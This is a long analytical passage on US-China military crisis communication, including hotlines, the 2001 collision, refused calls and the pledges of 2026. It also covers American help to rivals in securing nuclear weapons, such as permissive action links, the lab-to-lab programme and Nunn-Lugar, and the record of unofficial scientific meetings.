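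By then Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor in the Pacific, had told reporters that playing "bumper cars in the air" was not normal practice. Each government therefore learned much of the other's first account from public statements, which are hard to back away from. China released the crew after eleven days, after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance.

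The two militaries did not yet have a telephone link. Such a link could not have prevented the collision and might not have shortened those twelve hours by much. President George W. Bush could have used the presidential line but seems not to have done so. Chinese leaders were relying on reports from the military units involved and had to settle on a position before any official could speak for them.

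The maritime agreement did not prevent the collision either, although the United States had formally protested in December 2000 about how closely Chinese fighters were flying. The agreement did give the two sides a place to discuss the accident afterwards, at a special meeting on Guam in September 2001.

### Calls answered and calls refused

Some calls have gone through. In October 2020, US intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack in the last weeks of President Donald Trump's election campaign. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, on 30 October to say that no attack was coming. On 31 December the Chinese asked for another call, which took place on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley told the Senate that September that his task was to de-escalate, and that he had coordinated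 both calls with the defence secretary's office.

Beijing had reason to believe Milley, because Washington had nothing to gain if China expected an attack that was not coming. It is harder to judge whether the calls calmed anyone. China asked for the second call, which suggests that it found the first useful. But that call took place eight days after the request, so the arrangement was suited to a slow-moving crisis.

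In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks: those between regional commanders, those between defence policy officials, and the meetings on safety at sea under the maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and several other subjects. China was holding large exercises around Taiwan at the time, and the sea there was unusually crowded. But the defence telephone link remained in place, and the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November.

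Early in 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. According to the Pentagon, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin's office immediately asked for a secure call with Chinese defence minister Wei Fenghe, and China declined. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said on 9 February that, by using force, the United States had failed to create the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

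By refusing the call, Beijing passed up a chance to make its case. Milley said later that year that winds had probably blown the balloon off its route, and that American intelligence agencies were confident it had not gathered intelligence over the United States. China's explanation may have been partly true, and a minister could have offered it privately, with flight data for the Americans to compare with their own tracking. The immediate danger was small, since the balloon was unmanned and already in the sea, but the refusal showed that China would turn down even a call about an incident that was over.

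Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April. That month Austin also spoke by video with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many such conversations as the two governments tried to repair relations.

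American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, and have held no such formal meeting since. In July 2024 China announced that it was postponing the next round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin while both were in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes this as the first breakdown in a year. Lower-level talks continued, including the maritime meetings in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November.

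### The Chinese case

Many Chinese officials would deny that collisions near their coast are a shared risk, because they think the United States could remove the danger by staying away. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told other countries to "mind your own business". He said the best way to prevent incidents was for their warships and aircraft not to come close to China.

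From this point of view, a crisis line makes close surveillance safer and so encourages more of it. Chinese specialists often tell American ones that the lines are like seat belts for speeding drivers. The argument is coherent even if the lines reduce collisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States makes 1,000 surveillance flights a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, for an average of one collision a year. Better communication halves the risk of each flight, and the Americans, feeling safer, make 1,500 of them. Collisions fall to an average of 0.75 a year, but China faces 500 more flights, which leaves it worse off if it minds the flights more than the collisions.

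The evidence for that response is thin. The United States resumed its surveillance flights off China about five weeks after the 2001 collision. Since the collision did so little to deter the flights, a phone line probably wouldn't encourage them much. American officials add that the flights are lawful because foreign forces may operate freely beyond 12 nautical miles from a coast. China claims a right to restrict military surveillance out to 200 nautical miles. American officials also note that China has sent its own surveillance ships to watch American exercises off Hawaii. But American forces spend far more time near China's coast than Chinese forces spend near America's, so safer surveillance benefits Washington more.

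If the United States wants talks more than China does, China can also use them as leverage, above all over Taiwan. Beijing suspended military exchanges after large arms sales to the island in 2008 and 2010 as well. In July 2024 its foreign ministry blamed Washington for the loss of the nuclear talks, saying that arms sales to Taiwan had destroyed the political atmosphere for them. To a government that regards Taiwan as part of its own country, discussing restraint with the state arming the island seems odd. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss nuclear risks while other disputes continued, and that this made an arms race more likely.

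For years this leverage achieved very little, since the sales went on, but its effect in 2026 is less clear. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) notes that Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" and that in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Harding wants decisions about Taiwan kept out of any bargain with Beijing. He also argues that Washington should define stability as an absence of Chinese coercion, since a dialogue that restrains only American responses would favour China. The delay in the arms package is poor evidence that suspending talks works, because China had also put pressure on Washington through trade and rare-earth exports. Still, a Chinese official who had defended the suspensions could now point to Trump's willingness to bargain over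 the sales.

A third argument is that a weaker country may want the stronger one to remain unsure how it will react, because uncertainty makes the stronger one careful. Schelling wrote about such threats, which "leave something to chance". American commanders could use a clear set of signals and telephone numbers to learn how far they could safely go. Chinese officials reason similarly about nuclear weapons, where secrecy about numbers helps protect a small force from attack. China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

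This argument was more convincing in 2001 than it is now. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its neighbours have their own reasons to want it to behave predictably. Another weakness is that uncertainty restrains the Americans only because an encounter could get out of hand, which would hurt China too.

The last reason is that, in a crisis, Chinese officers cannot safely explain anything to foreigners until the leadership has decided what happened and whose fault it was. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, through a Central Military Commission that Xi chairs. The defence minister, whom American defence secretaries usually telephone, mostly handles relations with foreign militaries. Unlike India's and Pakistan's directors of military operations, he does not command forces. He also has good reason to be cautious, since the party expelled two former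 ministers, Wei and Li, in June 2024, accusing them of corruption.

Lack of authority explains the silence of April 2001 fairly well, but not that of February 2023, when Beijing had decided its position and gave a political reason for declining. The delay would also be easier to fix than the other problems. A duty officer could confirm that a message had arrived and say that an answer would follow, and the 1963 hotline agreement with Moscow required little more than that.

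### When Washington broke off contact

The United States has at times restricted military contacts with China, though American officials often present their side as the one that always wants to talk. President George H. W. Bush suspended military exchanges in June 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and high-level contacts did not fully resume until late 1993. In 1999 Congress passed a law barring exchanges that would show Chinese officers too much about how American forces fight. After the 2001 collision, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, cut back exchanges with the Chinese military and had his office review each proposed contact.

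In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest against Chinese weapons in the South China Sea. That September Washington imposed sanctions on Li Shangfu, then in charge of buying weapons for China's military, over purchases from Russia. When Li became defence minister in 2023, Beijing cited the sanctions as a reason not to let him meet Austin. Austin's side pointed out that the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but China predictably objected to sending a minister whom the United States was punishing. In February 2023 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called off a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, the day before it came down.

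Both governments seem to sometimes treat talks as a favour they can withdraw. The United States criticised China for breaking off talks in 2024. It had itself broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Cancelling a visit or an exercise is different, however, from refusing an urgent call. Most of Washington's suspensions stopped exchanges that could wait, and Rumsfeld's restrictions did not prevent the meeting on Guam. China has cut ordinary exchanges too, but it has also refused calls about particular incidents, which the lines exist to handle.

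### Why the agreement with Moscow worked better

The 1998 US-China maritime agreement, like the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, provides for regular meetings about dangerous encounters. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but China cancelled its meetings with the US over a politician's visit.

The most obvious difference is in the texts. The 1972 agreement contained rules and signals, while the 1998 one offered only consultations, so there was no agreed standard against which to judge a complaint. But this cannot be the main explanation, because the 2014 memorandum supplied rules and the dangerous flying got worse. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. (These are the Pentagon's own judgments of what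 was risky, though it published photographs and video of some of them.)

The roles of the two navies probably matter more. Soviet and American ships followed each other around the world and harassed each other's crews, so a rule against harassment protected both sides. Off China, American forces do most of the surveillance and Chinese forces do most of the intercepting. A rule that makes intercepts less aggressive therefore looks to Beijing like a concession with nothing in return.

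The United States and China also disagree about their legal rights across most of the area where their forces meet. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement covered the high seas, where both countries wanted to sail and spy freely. Their worst dispute afterwards, when Soviet ships bumped American ones off Crimea in 1988, came in waters where they disagreed about their rights. At the maritime meetings, American officers have tended to ask how to make intercepts safer, while Chinese officers have asked why the plane was there.

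China can also apply pressure with vessels outside the military agreements. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels, including civilian trawlers, surrounded the unarmed American surveillance ship *Impeccable* south of Hainan and forced it to stop. The 2014 memorandum applies to military ships and aircraft, so it would not have bound the trawlers. Although the Soviets had intelligence ships that looked like trawlers, their navy did most of the harassing, and the admirals who met every year could stop it.

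Finally, the Soviet and American navies ran their yearly meetings themselves, whereas Beijing treats the maritime consultations as part of the whole relationship, which gives it a reason to cancel them. Raul Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, argued in 2012 against offering China a copy of the Soviet agreement on avoiding collisions, partly because it would give superpower status to the Chinese navy.

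The Pentagon's first annual report on the Chinese military after the November 2023 summit found substantially fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft than in the previous two years. The talks had only just resumed, and the rules were the same ones that Chinese pilots had been ignoring, so the simplest explanation is that someone senior told the pilots to keep their distance. If so, the dangerous flying had been at least partly a policy, and technical talks could do little about it until the leaders changed their minds.

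### The pledge of September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the second of his three meetings with Trump that year. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed at the end of the visit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The AI incident channel came out of the same summit. The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In that report, Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, read the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship.

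A working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account, names the team leaders as Cynthia Carras, who heads the Pentagon's office for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. The teams discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Carras and Wang are the right people to draft a procedure, but neither could speak for their government in a crisis. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but China counts it as the fourth. If that count starts with the first meeting of such a group in October 2020, the two sides have missed several years.

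The Chinese defence ministry spoke warmly of the meeting. Its spokesman, Chen Xi, said the aim was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" and that China valued strategic communication with the American military, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Reporters had asked whether the American defence secretary and Pacific commander might soon visit China, but he announced no visit.

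This time the delay may come from Washington rather than Beijing. In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profil* relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the memorandum and that negotiators were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit. This account is second-hand and may be wrong, but Trump and Xi seem not to have announced a signing when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and neither government appears to have reported one by early December.

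Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), published in The Korea Times, notes that they set no timetable. Earlier in the year, American and Chinese officials had met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi, in his published remarks, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their own arsenals. That omission may matter more than the declaration, but it is too early to know whether he has dropped the condition.

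## Should a state help its rival make nuclear weapons safer?

Hotlines and advance notices help governments explain accidents, but they do little to stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a rival's weapons. The United States has tried to reduce that danger by helping its rivals lock up, guard and count their nuclear weapons and materials. It told the Soviet Union about a kind of lock for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and after 1991 it spent billions of dollars on nuclear security in Russia. It did much less with China, and most of that work stopped in 1999 amid charges of espionage. On the whole, help with guarding and counting seems to have been worthwhile. Help with the warheads themselves is riskier, because knowledge that makes a warhead safer can also make it a better weapon.

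### How the locks work

In December 1960 a group from Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a lone American soldier with a rifle. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was with the group, realised how easily an allied pilot could take off with a bomb. When he got home, he pressed for locks on the bombs.

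A **permissive action link** (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The troops who hold the weapon receive the code only with an order to use the weapon. The National Security Archive quotes American officials who wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the European allies until there was a plan to install PALs. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up that plan, a crash programme set out in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

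The first PALs were little more than combination locks added to existing weapons. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone trying one every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. Someone with tools might remove the lock instead. Later versions use longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If the code has six digits and the limit is, say, five attempts, a thief who guesses has five chances in a million. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that nobody can bypass it without taking the weapon apart. Such a lock is much more secure, but its designers need to know the warhead in detail.

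How well a lock works also depends on the people who set the code. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delayed launches than unauthorised ones. The Air Force has denied this.

### What Washington told Moscow

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. In 1963 American scientists explained the principle to Soviet colleagues through the Pugwash conferences but kept the designs secret.

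The United States gave up little by disclosing that its weapons had coded locks. Knowing that a bomb has a lock does not help anyone open it, and Soviet engineers could design their own. The news may also have reassured Moscow, which feared that West Germans would get control of American weapons. The Soviet Union later installed locks, but there is little public evidence of how much the American disclosures influenced that decision. In 1971 the two governments agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, each in its own way.

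Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States has shared this kind of technology with some countries and not others. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China in the 1990s, Russia in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001. He found that a government can pass on a simple idea openly, as McNaughton did. Complex methods require years of contact between engineers, because much of what engineers know is not in any document, and because each side has to learn what it can discuss without revealing secrets. A government may therefore want to help a rival and be unable to. (The study has attracted readers who hope that rivals will share methods for making AI safe.)

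Ding's argument explains something that a purely political account would miss, but four cases with the same donor make it hard to separate the influence of politics from that of personal ties between scientists. Engineers can only spend years getting to know each other if their governments allow it. In the 1990s, Russia was friendly and short of money, and it also had many scientists who knew their American counterparts.

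American experts have also helped without handing over a design. Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection* (1989) that they had listened to French weapons scientists describe their plans and told them whether they were on the right track. This method is slow, and the helper learns a great deal about the other side's weapons, which France, as an ally, could accept more easily than a rival could.

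Pakistan's case shows why a state may hesitate to accept such help. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, with equipment such as fences, helicopters and night-vision goggles. American officials decided against supplying permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Pakistan says it developed its own codes, and a country that builds its own locks from a published idea doesn't have to trust the country that published it.

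### China's requests

China was asking for help with PALs by the early 1980s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tells the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). At a banquet in Washington in 1979, Agnew met a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang and said he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. He was then invited to China, and said he would come if he could see Lop Nur, the country's nuclear test site.

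Agnew went in 1982 as a private citizen, the first Westerner to visit. He walked through the test tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. He also brought back a request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty bars states from helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had been testing weapons since 1964. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, since it tightly restricts what anyone may tell foreigners about weapon design.

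The Chinese continued to show Americans around. In June 1990 John Hopkins, who led the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites with four colleagues. Three of the five visitors worked in intelligence, as their hosts knew. One was Danny Stillman, who led the laboratory's intelligence division from 1978 to 1992 (Stillman 2001, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman*). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) credits him with learning more about China's nuclear weapons facilities than any other American. China presumably wanted Washington to know how good its weapons were, but the United States still gained the information.

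Hecker made his first trip in March 1994. The Soviet collapse had left Russian nuclear materials badly protected against theft, and he wanted to know whether China's were any safer. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found security "lax or non-existent". In October he took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the headquarters of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The facilities were primitive, but the scientists were candid and knew what other countries were doing.

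From such conversations, the Los Alamos group concluded in 1994 that China had built its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. The warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning that a fire or crash that set off the high explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. They also lacked the less sensitive explosives that American designers had adopted. An accident could have harmed anyone near a Chinese base, and conceivably people elsewhere if Beijing had mistaken it for an attack.

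Hecker wanted to start with basic science and work up to weapon safety, and his hosts were interested. The State Department approved contacts in July 1994 but limited them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. A committee from six government agencies supervised the scientists. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Help with PALs was out of the question, though the Los Alamos group thought China might already have got it from Russia. Ding adds that modern PALs were so integrated into warhead design that the two sides would have needed much more contact to discuss them usefully.

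That left a **lab-to-lab programme**, meaning direct technical exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories, although civilian institutes soon joined on both sides. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. Chinese officials and managers saw how to combine physical barriers, access controls and accurate measurement of the stock into one system, so that an alarm sounds if someone takes material and the accounts show the loss if the alarm fails. This kind of help is fairly safe to give a rival because it makes theft harder without improving the performance of a weapon.

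Both sides also learned other things. The Americans got a rare look at China's very secretive weapons programme. According to Hecker, the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited scientists, ran experiments and checked their computer codes.

### The espionage charge

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with Chinese documents that included details of the W88, the most advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, for reasons that remain unclear. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee then extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories.

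The committee's Republicans and Democrats unanimously approved its findings, which became public in May 1999 as the Cox Report. The report alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on a ballistic missile, and would use the information in its next generation of weapons. It also described scientific visits as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence.

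By then the New York Times had reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the laboratory had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling restricted data. They did not charge him with espionage, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. That month Joseph Cirincione listed ten of the most questionable statements that officials and others had made about Lee in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Hecker calls Lee's breaches of security "egregious", but says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

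Beijing replied to the Cox Report with a televised demonstration in which a man downloaded technical details of American warheads from American websites (Laris 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). This proved that some details were public, but the informant's documents contained more.

A panel of American experts under Admiral David Jeremiah had already examined the evidence and agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. The panel thought this had probably speeded up Chinese work by showing which approaches were worth pursuing. It thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. A presidential advisory board led by the former senator Warren Rudman was scathing about security at the laboratories, but it also complained that "possible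 damage has been minted as probable disaster". Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. (One of them, Wolfgang Panofsky, had worked closely with Chinese physicists for years, so he was hardly a neutral observer.)

The theft was real, and the main dispute is over how much it mattered. The lab-to-lab programme cannot have caused the W88 leak, because the informant's key document dated from 1988 and the programme began in 1994. That does not show that scientific contacts in general were safe. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and Livermore and was no relation of Wen Ho Lee, admitted that he had given Chinese scientists classified information in a Beijing hotel room in 1985, about using lasers to imitate nuclear explosions on a tiny scale. Laser fusion was also among the topics that Hecker's hosts proposed for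 cooperation in 1994. Also in 1997, the GAO reported that Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had obtained background checks on only about 5% of their visitors from countries that the government considered sensitive.

Hecker replies that Americans exaggerate the role of theft and underestimate China's own abilities. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, long before any of these visits, and he thinks its later progress came mostly from its own scientists and from students who had trained abroad. He took part in the programme and it was partly his idea, so he has reason to defend it. But his view of theft is fairly convincing, because the Jeremiah panel reached a similar one without having his stake in the programme.

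He is less convincing when he suggests that the contacts carried little risk. He says China wanted to learn "how" Americans did weapons science because such knowledge "could last forever", while particular secrets soon go out of date. If so, a visitor who saw nothing classified might still have learned something valuable. The China Academy of Engineering Physics later rebuilt itself along American lines, with its own graduate school and large experimental machines like those at the American laboratories. But much of this knowledge was available at American universities and in open publications, so closing the laboratories to Chinese visitors would not have kept it from China. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* makes a related complaint about civilian nuclear power, arguing that China's industry grew partly by systematically acquiring foreign technology, some of it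 through legal trade. Yanliang Pan, looking at the same history, argues that steady scientific diplomacy has benefited both countries.

The Jeremiah panel had recommended assessing the laboratory contacts, which it said might help improve safety and prevent the spread of weapons. Instead, Congress and the government discouraged them, and China broke them off. Hu Side, the former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker in 2004 that he wanted to resume them. But General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the weapons programme, required a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hu, the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose families suspected them of stealing their achievements. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get Washington to agree only to the word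 "legal", so the programme between the weapons laboratories never restarted.

### Russia after 1991

The United States went much further with Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several new countries, with guards and scientists whom the state could barely pay. In late November, Congress had passed a law proposed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme lasted more than twenty years in Russia.

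By 2012 the programme counted more than 7,600 warheads deactivated and about 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines destroyed. The Pentagon had spent roughly $8 billion on it across the former Soviet Union, and the Department of Energy had spent billions more protecting nuclear materials. The weapons totals overstate what the money achieved, because arms treaties required Russia to destroy many of the weapons anyway, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give theirs up. But Russia was nearly bankrupt, and without the help it would probably have dismantled its weapons more slowly and guarded them less well in the meantime.

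The Pentagon supplied Russia with bullet-resistant blankets to protect warheads in transit, and with equipment to make the railway wagons that carried them safer. Russia could use these without showing anybody a warhead. In December 1994 the two governments agreed on a warhead safety and security exchange, which let their weapons scientists discuss accidents, ageing explosives and protection against theft, as long as the information was unclassified. The agreement expired in the mid-2000s.

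Years of contact produced results that money alone probably could not have. At the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, experiments had left enough plutonium in tunnels for a dozen or more bombs, and scavengers looking for scrap metal were getting close to it. Only Russian scientists knew exactly what was there, and they told Hecker and his colleagues after getting to know them. Russia, Kazakhstan and the United States sealed the material in by 2012, which cost the United States about $150 million. This strongly supports Ding's argument, since Russia had to admit where it had abandoned bomb material.

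The partnership weakened as Russia recovered. Russian officials disliked being treated as a charity case and resented American access to their sites. Moscow let the main agreement lapse in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two governments cut back the remaining cooperation, and at the end of that year Moscow told the Americans it would accept no more help securing most of its nuclear sites. The destruction of submarines was permanent, but fences and sensors need maintenance, and Americans can no longer check whether anyone is maintaining them.

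China also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories. Hecker found signs of cooperation from 1992 onwards, and in 2020 the Chinese academy was still writing to its Russian partners about their long friendship. The two sides seem to have worked mainly on weapons science and much less on security. Moscow remained in contact with the academy after 1999, when Washington no longer was.

### Does safety encourage recklessness?

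Critics of helping a rival make its nuclear weapons safer can argue that the rival will then take more risks with them. A general who fears that a warhead might explode in a crash, or that a local commander might fire it without permission, has good reason to keep it in guarded storage. If the warhead has good locks and safer explosives, he may put it on a missile and send it to the front.

The best evidence that making nuclear weapons safer can encourage a state to deploy more of them comes from the United States. Kennedy halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to Europe because the weapons had no locks, and allowed deliveries to resume once he had a plan to install locks. The American stockpile in Europe grew to about 7,300 weapons by 1971. NATO would probably have demanded many of them anyway, but the locks removed an objection to deploying them.

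Whether locks make the rival more dangerous depends on how much they change each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10 in 10,000 chance that somebody fires one of its weapons without permission and a 5 in 10,000 chance that its leaders launch by mistake. Locks cut the first risk to 1 in 10,000. If the leaders respond by keeping more missiles ready to fire, and the risk of a mistaken launch doubles to 10, the total still falls from 15 to 11. If that risk triples to 15, the total rises to 16. Locks cannot stop a launch that leaders order by mistake, so the objection is strongest for a state that would keep its weapons in storage without locks.

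Western analysts believe that for decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Withholding American help with safety did not preserve that practice. China now has about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon says it is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, which means keeping some of them armed. China evidently solved the safety problems itself or decided to accept them. Locks against unauthorized use now matter more to everyone than they did when the warheads were in storage.

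A better objection to helping with warhead design is that an American who helped China make its warheads safer would have found it hard to avoid helping to improve them in other ways. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. He later learned from a book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang that China had carried out one of those tests on 7 October, while Hecker was visiting Mianyang. According to Zhang, the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. The tests of those years did produce safer warheads, but the warheads were also smaller and lighter.

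### The centre near Beijing

After 1999 the United States could still work with China's civilian nuclear agencies. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 Chinese facilities holding radioactive materials that terrorists might have wanted for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radiation. At the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, China promised to build a national training centre. In January 2011 the two governments signed an agreement to build it together, and it opened in Beijing's Fangshan District in March 2016.

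China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs the site. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, writes that it trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers. It is less clear how much the centre and the earlier civilian work have improved security at China's weapons sites. Hecker says in one place that he is not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, and in another that the cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites. His more cautious statement is easier to believe, because Americans lost direct contact with the weapons complex in 1999.

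Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped, but experts have continued some of the work unofficially. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first saw terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits to persuade them otherwise.

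The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two Chinese organisations, one of which runs the centre, have held a separate series of unofficial meetings since 2018. The latest took place at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. According to NTI, the experts discussed AI in nuclear security, new types of reactor and international rules. Thorpe reports they agreed that people must stay involved in every AI-supported decision inside a nuclear facility, and that nuclear facilities should never be targets in war. Both accounts come from the American organiser, and neither mentions a disagreement.

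Nobody at the meeting could make commitments on behalf of a government. Most of these conclusions would be easy for either government to accept, but the discussion of small modular reactors was more awkward for both. Companies hope to sell these reactors widely because they are cheap to build, but the experts recognised that the reactors would need extra protection, which would cancel out many of the savings.

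## What have unofficial meetings of scientists achieved?

An unofficial meeting, like the one near Beijing in July 2026, can change policy only if a participant later persuades an official. This has probably happened a few times. American scientists helped convince their Soviet counterparts that missile defences could be dangerous, and in 1986 a private American group put seismic sensors near a Soviet nuclear test site. There is much less evidence that the recent US-China meetings on AI have changed anything.

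### How a private conversation reaches a government

Organisers usually invite experts whom officials will listen to, such as former ministers, retired generals and scientists who advise the government. Many meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Back home, participants pass on what they heard by writing a memo or having lunch with a former colleague who is still in office.

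Governments tolerate these meetings because they are cheap and easy to disown. An official can learn how the other side's experts react to an idea without having proposed it. Governments occasionally use the participants as messengers. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had two Frenchmen take Hanoi an American offer about the bombing of North Vietnam. One of them was a scientist he knew through the Pugwash conferences. The offer came to nothing, and Washington could have denied making it.

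### Pugwash and the test ban

The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. According to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, participants meet in private and as individuals, but many have advised governments, so their ideas tend to reach officials quickly.

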